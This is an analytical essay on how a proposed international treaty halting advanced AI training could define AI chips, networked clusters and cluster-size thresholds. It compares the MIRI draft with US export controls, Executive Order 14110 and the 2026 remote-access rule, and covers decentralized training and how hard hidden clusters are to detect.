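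The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. In November 2026 the agency narrowed the ways designers in certain countries can overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that high-bandwidth memory sold separately has its own paragraph in the export list, 3A090.c.

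### How the US definition developed

Export control classification number (ECCN) 3A090 identifies advanced AI chips in US export law. It is the best-tested definition available because NVIDIA has stood to earn billions of dollars by finding gaps in it.

The first version, in the October 2022 controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by bit length had to be at least 4,800, which is the same as a TPP of 4,800 or about 0.3 H100-equivalents. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The rule included this bandwidth condition because training needs fast links between chips.

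Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a maker could avoid the rule by missing either one. NVIDIA slowed the chip-to-chip links and kept all of the arithmetic speed that matters most for AI. Its A800 was an A100, the company's previous flagship, with the links reduced from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with the links reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s.

Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. It used chips that fell outside the US definition to train a model that the MIRI draft would have banned.

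The October 2023 revision, which the Federal Register published as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), removed the old paragraph and put two simpler ones in its place. The bandwidth condition disappeared. The new paragraphs use TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
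|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that fits any row is covered, except for slower chips not designed or marketed for data centres. That wording also affects gaming cards.

The density limit stops a maker from splitting a fast chip into several slower ones and selling them together. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit, but its density would still be 19. To sell a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800, a maker would have to bring its density below 1.6 by spreading the same arithmetic over about 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of an H100's die. Silicon made with old manufacturing processes doesn't count towards the area, so a maker can't use it to lower the density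 cheaply.

Density also helps distinguish CPUs from AI chips. The Intel processor in the earlier table has a TPP of nearly 2,000, but this is spread over roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 1.2. The distinction may not last, because a 128-core version at the same clock speed would have a TPP of about 4,200, and its classification would then depend on density alone.

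| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | ≈2,370 | 900 | ≈2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

### The rules in force in 2026

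The definition itself still contains no limit on memory bandwidth for processors, but memory bandwidth has affected US export licensing for China since January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter must meet several further conditions.

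Those limits are 1.3 and 1.9 times the H100's values. The two chips the rule gives as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X, fall within both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the TPP limit, so officials appear to have set that limit to include it. NVIDIA's B200 exceeds both limits.

A chip that exceeds the limit on either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth does not qualify for the easier review, so makers cannot compensate for slower arithmetic with faster memory, as NVIDIA did with the H20. The definition of memory bandwidth also covers memory put somewhere unusual, because it includes ordinary graphics memory as well as high-bandwidth stacks and counts any connection to memory that does not count as link bandwidth. A treaty that used memory bandwidth in its unit could copy this definition almost word for word.

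Exporters must also state each chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in specifications since launch. An independent laboratory then checks a sample it chooses from the shipment, which is a working precedent for the sample testing a treaty body would need.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its summary lists no changes to the TPP or density limits. The rule follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so an ordinary data-centre GPU is now an "SI semiconductor". If a treaty against artificial superintelligence used these terms, readers would confuse the machines it permits with the ones it forbids.

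### How well the 2023 revision worked

Aarne and Petrie argued in April 2025 that the 2023 revision seems to have covered the relevant chips, so widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. They take this as evidence that officials can define AI chips well enough for policy, but do not propose using the US thresholds in an international agreement.

The claim is right about the A800 and H800. Without the bandwidth condition, NVIDIA could no longer sell China a chip with an H100's full arithmetic speed. If smugglers were taking risks to get the covered chips, the definition evidently included chips that buyers badly wanted.

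It is wrong about legal circumvention in general. By reported specifications, NVIDIA's next three chips for China each stayed just under a different limit. The H20's TPP of about 2,370 is below 2,400, the L20's density of about 3.1 is below 3.2, and the L2's TPP of about 1,540 is below 1,600. In April 2025, the month Aarne and Petrie published their report, the United States wrote to NVIDIA to impose a licence requirement on the H20 and on other chips matching its memory or link bandwidth.

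Restricted companies could also get around the controls by renting chips abroad instead of importing them. Tang and Tran describe this remote cloud access as "a path of least resistance". Whether all such arrangements were lawful is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the US government's new assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". Either way, a better definition of the chip would not have helped, because the existing definition already covered the rented chips.

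The experience supports a narrower conclusion than Aarne and Petrie's. Officials can write a definition that reliably covers chips that are fast at arithmetic. But they took a year to correct their first attempt, and another year and a half to act against a chip whose strength was its memory. Those delays were harmful but tolerable for a policy meant to preserve an American lead. Under a halt, officials could not easily recover the chips that the definition missed during such delays.

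### What a treaty could borrow

The measurements would transfer well because TPP, performance density and total memory bandwidth are properties of the chip, and are the same in Beijing as in California. The presumption about unpackaged dies would also transfer. Laboratory testing would too if both sides trusted the laboratory, which currently has to be American.

The legal mechanisms of export controls would not suit a treaty. An export rule applies when somebody ships a chip, and the exporter has to classify it, supply the evidence and face the penalties. But most chips that a treaty must find are already installed, often in the country that made the rule. Export controls also depend on the destination. For example, the November 2026 rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not when the customer's ultimate parent company is American and the exporter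 reports the transaction. China would be very unlikely to accept a treaty definition with that exception. The United States can also change its rules alone and immediately, as it did in January 2026 without prior notice or public comment, whereas a treaty's members would have to agree on any change.

The thresholds also need a different purpose. Under 3A090 a chip is either covered or not, so 1.3 million H20s could go uncounted. A treaty that adds up capacity would count them at their fractional value, and its definition of an AI chip would only have to exclude the chips in phones, cars and office servers. The lowest US limits could do this. A treaty might count every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 1.6. That would include the H20 and the WSE-3 and leave out the other four chips in the first table.

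NVIDIA's L2, which is about a tenth as fast as an H100, would also not count as an AI chip, and a buyer could assemble a few hundred of them. The treaty would therefore need a second clause that counts any chips, however slow, once somebody networks them to train or run AI models.

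## Deciding when separate chips form one cluster

Whether chips exceed a limit on cluster size depends on which ones officials count together. If a company has eight H100s in each of three cities, officials could count them as one cluster of 24, which is over the MIRI draft's limit, or as three clusters of eight, which are not. A connection between chips cannot be the only test, because almost every computer can reach almost every other over the internet.

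Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above a certain size. Chips make up a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers, added up, is greater than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

There are also two size limits, and exceeding either is enough: the combined speed of 16 H100s, or their combined accelerator memory of 1,280 GB.

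Chips count together if they meet any one of the conditions, so an owner has to avoid all of them to stay outside the rule. By contrast, NVIDIA avoided the 2022 US export rule just by slowing its chips' links. A set of 24 H100s in one room counts together even if the links are slow or the chips are still in their boxes.

### Why 25 Gbit/s

The bandwidth condition matters for chips in different places. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters wanted a limit below the speed of the links between AI servers but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, about 400 times slower than the 25 Gbit/s limit. However, the Swiss provider Init7 has sold households a 25 Gbit/s line since 2021, which is at the limit but not over it.

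Link speed matters because servers training one model together normally send each other large messages. Each server typically has its own copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every batch, the servers exchange their proposed changes to the parameters to keep the copies identical. There is one proposed change per parameter, so the messages are as large as the model.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 of these exchanges. Over home connections each exchange would take eight days, and the whole run 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, an exchange at 25 Gbit/s would take 29 minutes and the run about 13 years.

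Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data while they answer different users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two small servers. It averaged about a gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 times less, when the servers were answering queries. Fast links therefore suggest that someone could be training a model, at least by the usual methods.

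The reason for the 25 Gbit/s threshold is that homes and offices rarely have such fast connections. That reasoning applies to a single link, but the draft's wording adds up the bandwidth between all the servers. Thirty servers in thirty branch offices, each with an ordinary 1 Gbit/s business line, therefore seem to count as networked because they have 30 Gbit/s in total.

The definition also leaves open whether bandwidth means the most a link can carry or what it carries at a given time. Capacity would be the better choice because an inspector can read it off the equipment and it does not change from hour to hour.

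### Training that communicates less often

The 13-year estimate assumes that the servers exchange model updates after every batch. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a method in which each server or group of servers trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps between exchanges. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss in model quality. Researchers have since found ways to shrink the messages as well.

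The loss grows as more groups take part. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight is equivalent to dividing the computation available for training by 1.5. Extrapolating from this, a network of 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model, which would not make such training impossible.

By December 2025, the three largest runs to train a new model over the internet were those for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research, and Nous Research's Consilience 40B. They had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, each roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Under the MIRI draft, all three would have needed approval, but none would have reached the 10^24 FLOP threshold for a ban.

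Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the largest runs in data centres. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI nevertheless forecasts that they will not catch up this decade, because it expects volunteers and small companies to struggle to assemble enough chips. It does not expect bandwidth to be the limit any time soon. Past projects such as Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, suggest that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

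The forecast offers limited reassurance for a halt because it compares internet training with a frontier that keeps advancing, whereas the draft's ban stays at 10^24 FLOP. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, fast enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. However, Templar and the others are public projects that recruit openly, so governments could order them to stop, and their growth is weak evidence of how large a secret network could become.

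After a 2026 simulation of training spread over many sites, MIRI added the memory limit to the definition instead of lowering the bandwidth limit. A lower bandwidth limit would not solve the problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers inside a monitored facility, where inspectors want to allow running models but not training them. That figure would be useless for deciding which chips form one cluster, because almost any home broadband connection exceeds it.

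### Speed and memory

The two size limits allow nearly the same number of chips for most new data-centre models, but not for some older ones. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, is about a third as fast as the H100, but one common version has the same 80 GB of memory. An owner could keep 50 of these A100s under the speed limit but only 16 under the memory limit.

A university department with three eight-chip A100 servers would therefore have a covered cluster and would have to move it out of its own machine room. The cluster's speed is only 7.6 H100-equivalents, less than half the limit, but its memory comes to 1,920 GB. At half their peak speed, the 24 chips would need more than eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They pose little danger alone, but the memory limit covers them because they could add to the computing power of a larger network.

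The speed limit is still necessary. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is a set of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, which together are about as fast as 30 H100s but have only 1,024 GB of memory.

An annex would also have to define which memory counts. MIRI describes the new test as a limit on high-bandwidth memory, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory". This broader term would include the cheaper graphics memory on gaming and workstation cards, which many more people own.

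### Neighbours, campuses and hosting centres

The draft's other examples include three H100 servers "residing in the same building" and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a single system of 384 Ascend chips. Both are easy cases because each is in one place and nothing suggests the chips have more than one owner.

Suppose instead that a biotech company keeps ten H100s on the second floor of an office building and a film studio keeps ten on the fifth. If a building is one place, as the example of the three servers implies, the 20 chips are a covered cluster even if the firms have no connection to each other and neither firm's chips would be covered alone. The draft does not specify which firm must act, or how soon. Its 120-day deadline starts when the agreement enters into force, and there is no grace period for clusters that form later.

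Ignoring ownership lets inspectors count the chips in a building without first working out who owns them. But it also makes one firm's legal position depend on what its neighbour buys. US air-pollution rules avoid this by adding pollution sources together only if they are on adjacent properties and under common control.

A campus raises the opposite problem, because it has one owner and several buildings. A university might have 12 H100s in its physics building and 12 in its medical school. If the fibre between them carries 10 Gbit/s, the chips do not meet the bandwidth condition for a single cluster. Upgrading the fibre to 100 Gbit/s would make them a covered cluster, even if the university bought no more chips. If researchers run one job across both buildings, the chips count together however slow the fibre is, because they are then networked to perform a workload together.

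That third condition is the only one that makes slow, widely spread training count as a single cluster, but it is also the vaguest. Universities often have one queue that sends each job to whichever machine is free, even if the machines are in different buildings and no job uses more than one building. A retailer might have a small server in each shop to answer customers' questions, with a central system that sends each question to the least busy server. The draft could be read either way on whether these machines "perform workloads together". Limiting the condition to chips that contribute to the same training run would exclude both examples, but it would also exclude large networks that only run existing models.

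Similar wording has already led to a lawsuit. The US Environmental Protection Agency once treated a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, as one source of pollution because they worked together. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" referred to distance and that working together was not enough. The MIRI draft lists place and function as separate conditions, which avoids that dispute, but it defines neither.

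A hosting centre rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. If 20 tenants have one H100 each, all 20 chips are part of a covered cluster. The rule is easier to defend here than in the office building because the chips are close together, the operator already controls access, and it has a contract with every tenant. An office landlord has no reason to know what tenants keep in their server rooms. A treaty could make the hosting centre's operator register all the tenants' chips and, if the centre is large enough to justify inspectors, turn it into a monitored facility without moving anyone's hardware.

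The phrase "any set of AI chips" is the most problematic. It doesn't specify an owner or a location, and the "or" that follows suggests that it means something other than a networked cluster. Read literally, it includes 17 H100s owned by 17 unrelated people on different continents. On that reading, every AI chip in the world belongs to some covered cluster, and the three conditions serve no purpose. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this, because another article allows chips outside covered clusters to stay where they are. Their notes describe clusters as "sets of interconnected chips above a small size".

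Deleting the phrase would leave a smaller gap. A company with ten H100s in each of 50 cities, and no fast links between the sites, would have no covered cluster, even though it owned 500 chips and could bring them together at any time. The wording "any set of AI chips under common ownership or control" would cover the company but not the strangers.

### Splitting and rotating chips

Some owners will want to stay just below the limit, wherever it is set. The draft forbids states to split up, conceal or reassign chips to evade consolidation, or to keep a set of chips from counting as a covered cluster when it otherwise would. Without this clause, owners could use the 120 days allowed for consolidating chips to disperse them instead.

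Smaller sets of chips may stay outside monitored facilities, but a separate clause bars anyone from combining them into a covered cluster, using them for prohibited training or rotating them "among sites to defeat monitoring". Inspectors visit one site at a time, so their count can miss chips that move between visits.

Both clauses depend heavily on motive, which is hard to prove. US banking law has the same difficulty. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit is a crime only if the customer does it to avoid the report. A laboratory with three H100 servers might likewise sell one simply because its grant has run out. A reference date, which the draft lacks, would remove much of the doubt. For example, any set above the limit on the day governments announced negotiations could count as covered, whatever its owner did with it afterwards.

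The requirement to give 14 days' notice of transfers is probably more useful against rotation, because it applies to AI chips in sets of any size. An unreported transfer breaks the agreement whatever the reason.

New clusters can also form through ordinary purchases. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect these clusters, and Scher and colleagues apply this duty to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They considered requiring registration of every such chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for after the first inventory. All of these duties fall on states, so each government would need its own laws to bind owners.

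The drafting mistakenly leaves out sets with exactly 16 H100-equivalents, including the very common case of two standard H100 servers. It defines a covered cluster as having "greater than 16" H100-equivalents, while the clause on smaller sets describes them as having "less than 16".

### How US rules have defined a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the requirement covered only clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

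The connection could be transitive, meaning that if one machine has a fast link to a second and the second has a fast link to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. This avoids the MIRI draft's problem with sums, because each link must be fast.

A capacity of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 51,000 in 8-bit. The order did not say which format to use. The choice soon mattered for xAI's Colossus, which opened in 2024 with a reported 100,000 H100s, just below the limit in 16-bit arithmetic but almost twice the limit in 8-bit.

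In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule. It kept the 10^20 figure and specified that it excluded sparsity, but still did not set a number format. It raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so two sites with a fast enough connection would have counted as one cluster. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

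The remote access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026 instead requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Foreign subsidiaries of these companies also count. The limit equals about 758 H100s. One rack of 72 Rubins, at about 640 H100-equivalents, is below it, and two racks are above it.

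| Definition | What joins the chips | Limit in H100-equivalents | Whose chips count |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Same place, or over 25 Gbit/s in total, or working together | 16, by speed or memory | Anyone's |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One data centre and links over 100 Gbit/s | ≈101,000 in 16-bit; ≈51,000 in 8-bit | Those of whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster |
| Proposed reporting rule (2024) | Links over 300 Gbit/s | The same | The same, for US companies and individuals |
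| Remote access rule (2026) | One data centre, or several "linked data centers" | ≈758 | Those serving customers based in the listed countries |

The limits differ so much mainly because the 2023 order was meant to collect information about the very largest clusters, while the MIRI draft is meant to prevent banned training runs.

The 2026 rule gives no bandwidth figure. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This test resembles the MIRI draft's third condition, but it is narrower if sites must do all three. In that case, the university's two buildings, which share one job queue, might not count as linked.

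The rule also counts the computing power that certain customers can use, whatever else is in the building. A hosting centre with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without passing the limit, but not 800. There is some doubt about whether to add different customers' computing power together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, which would give different answers for two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of aggregation are key issues for companies to raise in the public consultation, which runs until January 2027. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers covered by the rule from the rest.

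A treaty could combine this approach with the MIRI draft's by counting both the chips at each site, whoever owned them, and all the chips that one person or organisation owned or rented, wherever they were. The second count would rely on sales and rental records, so better training methods would not weaken it as they have weakened the bandwidth test. It would work badly against buyers who used other people's names. The US rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

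## Setting the size above which a cluster is covered

Once officials know which chips to add together, they need a threshold for the total. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents mainly by asking how long an owner with that much hardware would need to secretly reach each of their limits on training runs.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

In the formula for training time, the speed a chip achieves is its peak speed times its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches in practice:

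time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

An H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 16 of them at 50 per cent utilisation perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft begins to require approval, takes 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, takes two years.

The same formula can be turned round to give a cluster size:

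number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (time × peak speed × utilisation)

Someone then has to decide how long a banned run should take. The table shows how many H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in each stated time.

| Arithmetic and utilisation | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 214 | 107 | 53 | 21 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 128 | 64 | 32 | 13 |
| 8-bit, one sixth | 192 | 96 | 48 | 19 |
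| 8-bit, 50% (MIRI draft) | 64 | 32 | **16** | 6 |
| 4-bit, 50% (newer chips only) | 32 | 16 | 8 | 3 |

The thresholds in the table range from 3 to 214 for the same limit on training. The table includes a row for one-sixth utilisation because DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, which it trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic, imply roughly that rate. At one-sixth utilisation, 16 H100s would need six years to do a banned amount of training. A hidden cluster of two servers would probably do better than a sixth, because it would waste less time passing data around than DeepSeek's 2,048 chips did, but 50 per cent still looks high. By contrast, the 4-bit row shows that preserving the two years against newer chips would mean lowering the threshold to 8.

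The cluster size threshold also scales in proportion to the training limit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under MIRI's other assumptions, a treaty that banned only those models could exempt clusters of 160 H100s. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would correspond to clusters of 1,600 H100s.

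The allowed time is the least technical input and the hardest to justify. Scher and colleagues call two years "somewhat impractical" for someone training in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion post by the same team, adds that a run that long would be unprecedented and "might be detected". But the halt itself could last for decades. If they kept working, 16 H100s could complete ten banned runs in 20 years, one after another. Making even one such run take 20 years would require a threshold of 1.6 H100s.

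The cost would not stop a determined company either. The hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and two years of electricity would add tens of thousands of dollars. The value of the two-year figure therefore depends on the chance of catching somebody within two years.

### Runs that 16 chips can finish quickly

Sixteen H100s reach the 10^22 FLOP limit in a week, so the cluster threshold does almost nothing to enforce the duty to get approval for medium-sized runs. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think small-scale training on uncovered chips probably poses little risk, as long as the ban on AI research also holds. Over two years, though, the owner of such a cluster could do a hundred runs of that size and use them to try training methods that are not on the approved list inspectors would enforce.

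The threshold leaves a worse gap for existing models. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on their further training, and 16 H100s can reach it in 73 days. Scher and colleagues do not mention this limit when they argue for the number 16. They consider only 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For a banned modification to take two years, the threshold would again have to be 1.6 H100s.

Memory limits narrow this gap somewhat. Fully retraining a model with standard methods takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters. Retraining a larger model would require adjusting only a small part of the parameters or keeping some of the data in slower memory. But many capable public models have fewer than 80 billion parameters, and improving one is an easier way to get a stronger model than training one from scratch.

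### Hobbyists, and how hard clusters are to find

Scher and colleagues give two other kinds of reason for a threshold of 16. One is that it spares ordinary people. Very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and nobody would cross the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles. This is a good argument against a threshold of 1, but not for choosing 16 over 30 or 100, which would spare hobbyists even more reliably.

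The remaining reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. The table combines their figures for training time, their schedule for registering clusters, and their comments on how hard clusters of each size are to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 days | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 0.012 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
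| 1,000 | 0.1 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 731 days | Year 2 | Probably challenging |
| 1 | 117 days | 11,691 days (32 years) | Never | Not sought |

The largest clusters in the table are hard to hide, mostly because of the power they use and the heat they give off. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has its own electrical substation, and its waste heat shows up in thermal images. Larger sites need transmission lines that are visible even in commercial satellite pictures. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would also be visible by satellite. It might instead hide the chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

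For clusters of around 1,000 H100s, satellites are only somewhat useful and power monitoring is no longer among the useful methods. Investigators would turn to the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, interviews with the technicians who build and cool data centres, and inspections of suspicious buildings.

Scher and colleagues rate four methods as very useful for a government searching its own territory for clusters of 16 H100s: compulsory reporting, offers to buy or house people's chips, sting operations, and monitoring of the black market. All four depend on the owner doing something, so they would miss someone who bought three servers before the agreement and then neither reports nor sells them. The best remaining evidence is the seller's records, which Scher and colleagues consider only somewhat useful at this size. Those records may also name only a front company. Scher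 and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,000 clusters of 16.

Checking on another state is harder still. They rate compulsory reporting as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16, which seems generous, since a government hiding clusters will leave them out of its reports. Whistleblowers and black-market intelligence suit that case better because neither depends on the suspected government's cooperation.

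The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It says it chose not to give much weight to ease of monitoring, which would favour higher limits. States can hope to verify one another's compliance for clusters above about 100. Between 16 and about 100, the rule works more like an ordinary criminal law, which most people obey and which lets the police act when they happen to learn of a violation. That has some value against private groups, but it would do little to reassure the United States about a secret Chinese project, or China about a secret American one.

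### The phased schedule

Registering the largest clusters first makes sense because they could finish a banned run soonest and are the easiest to find. Before the agreement took effect, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and preparing secure buildings to receive chips from elsewhere.

On the first day, owners of covered clusters would have to report them. Officials and international staff would go to sites above 10,000, mainly to stop anyone from removing chips. Any chip that received a software update from then on would get location tracking. As the search moved to smaller clusters, inspectors would accompany major transfers of chips to larger facilities.

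The registration deadlines closely match the training times only for the smallest clusters in each size group. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 11.7 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and must be registered by day 10, while a cluster of 100 needs 117 days and must be registered by day 100. The largest clusters in each group could finish a banned run well before the deadline. A cluster of 9,000 H100s needs 1.3 days, but the authorities have ten days to find it. One with 900 needs 13 days and could stay unregistered for 100 days, and one with 90 needs 130 days and could stay unregistered for two years.

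If the aim is to reach every cluster before it can finish a banned run, the deadline for each group should be based on its largest cluster. Clusters above 1,000 would then be due on about the first day, those above 100 by day 12, and those above 16 by day 117. The last deadline is almost the same as the 120-day limit in Article V of the draft, so Article V has the better deadline for small clusters, although the schedule in the appendix allows a more realistic amount of time for the search.

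Separating the duties to report, to move or monitor, and to search would remove most of the conflict. Owners would have to report on the first day, as the schedule already provides. States would have 120 days to move or monitor every reported cluster, and a continuing duty to search for unreported ones. As Article V stands, a government that discovered a hidden cluster of 20 H100s in month 18 would have been in breach for more than a year, however hard it had searched, so it would have a reason to keep quiet about the discovery.

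Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any phased approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The danger depends heavily on the pace. In their notes on Article V, they sketch a slower alternative that allows 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. A site with 20,000 could do a banned run in about 14 hours, so 40 days would give it ample time to do one and then move some of the chips out.

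Proponents of phasing cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. The precedent shows that states will sign an agreement limited to what they can verify. The aftermath is less encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and continued testing for more than 25 years.

### Eight

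The lowest number in the debate is eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, suggested in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They write that "the safest bet would be to set the threshold low", and their suggestion would make it illegal to keep nine such GPUs in a garage without international monitoring. They offer eight as an example, without a derivation like the one for 16. The draft treaty on the book's website uses 16.

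The two numbers may be closer than they look. If "the most advanced GPUs from 2024" means H200s, eight of them equal eight H100-equivalents. But NVIDIA also began shipping the B200 late that year, and eight B200s equal about 18 H100-equivalents.

Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book, reports that mainstream AI safety organisations see such policies as impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy if implemented. *Book Review*, in the AI publication Transformer, describes Yudkowsky and Soares's remedies as draconian but understandable given their beliefs. Its main complaint is that they spend far too little time explaining why policymakers should choose these measures over others.

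Later work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answers part of that complaint, because the November 2025 draft and the companion post explain where the numbers come from. The objection about implementation also has merit, and MIRI partly agrees with it. The economic objection has less to do with the threshold. Under the draft, large data centres would stay open and keep running existing models, and most of the economic damage would come from the bans on large training runs and on research. Raising the cluster threshold from 8 to 800 would spare many laboratories and small companies from moving their chips, but it would not bring back the investment that depends on ever larger models.

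Scher and colleagues say that the threshold might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents in any case. On their assumptions, this would double the time needed to complete a banned training run, to four years, and to make a banned modification to an existing model, to about five months. It would also cover every owner of two standard H100 servers. They do not explain how authorities could enforce a threshold of 8 if they already find 16 challenging.

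### Sixty-four and above

One reader who commented online on the draft thought 16 too low and proposed about 64. The largest training runs at the time took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the commenter reasoned, the rule only had to keep hidden clusters well behind them. Allowing for training methods ten times as efficient, and asking that a hidden cluster take 50 years to catch up, gives 64 H100s:

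5 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (50 years × 10^15 FLOP/s × 50%) ≈ 64

A member of the MIRI team replied that the gap between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP explained most of the disagreement, and that the calculation should use 8-bit speeds. That correction alone lowers 64 to 32. The tenfold allowance is also small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so two more years at that rate would use up nearly all of the allowance.

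The main disagreement is about the starting point. The commenter treats the largest existing models as a demonstrated safe level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also believes that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but suspects they were close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. The post compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

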